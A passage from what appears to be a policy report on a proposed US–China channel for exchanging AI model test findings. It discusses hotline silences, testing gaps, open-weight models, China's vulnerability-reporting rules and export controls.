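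One side may stop talking. China left calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline unanswered after NATO aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after American and Chinese military aircraft collided in 2001. A separate line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and China left it unused during disputes in 2022 and 2023. Elmgren and Koh cite these examples to argue for a channel that staff use regularly for non-emergency exchanges. Routine contact would not prevent a political boycott, but it would make silence easier to notice, and technical staff would at least know whom to call.

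If China sent no warnings, its silence would be hard to interpret, because it might be hiding its findings or might not have run the tests. Knight and Singer consider China's testing capacity weaker than America's, though they mention that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 models in July 2025 and identified biological and chemical risks in most of them. Every few months, each government could briefly state which dangers it had tested for, even if it had nothing to report. The other government could then tell a gap in testing from a refusal to share findings.

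The United States would still have good reason to send some warnings if China sent none. American testers can download Chinese open-weight models and measure their abilities, as CAISI has done, so the United States depends less on Chinese reports. Chinese testers cannot do this with a restricted American model. But a one-sided arrangement would be hard to defend in Congress. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also thinks distrust could hinder even limited exchanges of technical information, EconoTimes reports.

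Domestic law could defeat the purpose of a carefully written warning. If the United States described a bug in a product sold in China, and Chinese officials passed the description to the product's maker, the RMSV would require the maker to report the bug to MIIT. China would be no better protected, since nothing in the American arrangements made public so far would stop the NSA from using a Chinese report. Keeping specific bugs out of the channel would remove the most obvious danger to both sides.

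Export controls or classification rules may bar a sender from sharing a finding, so each government should approve a standard form of warning in advance.
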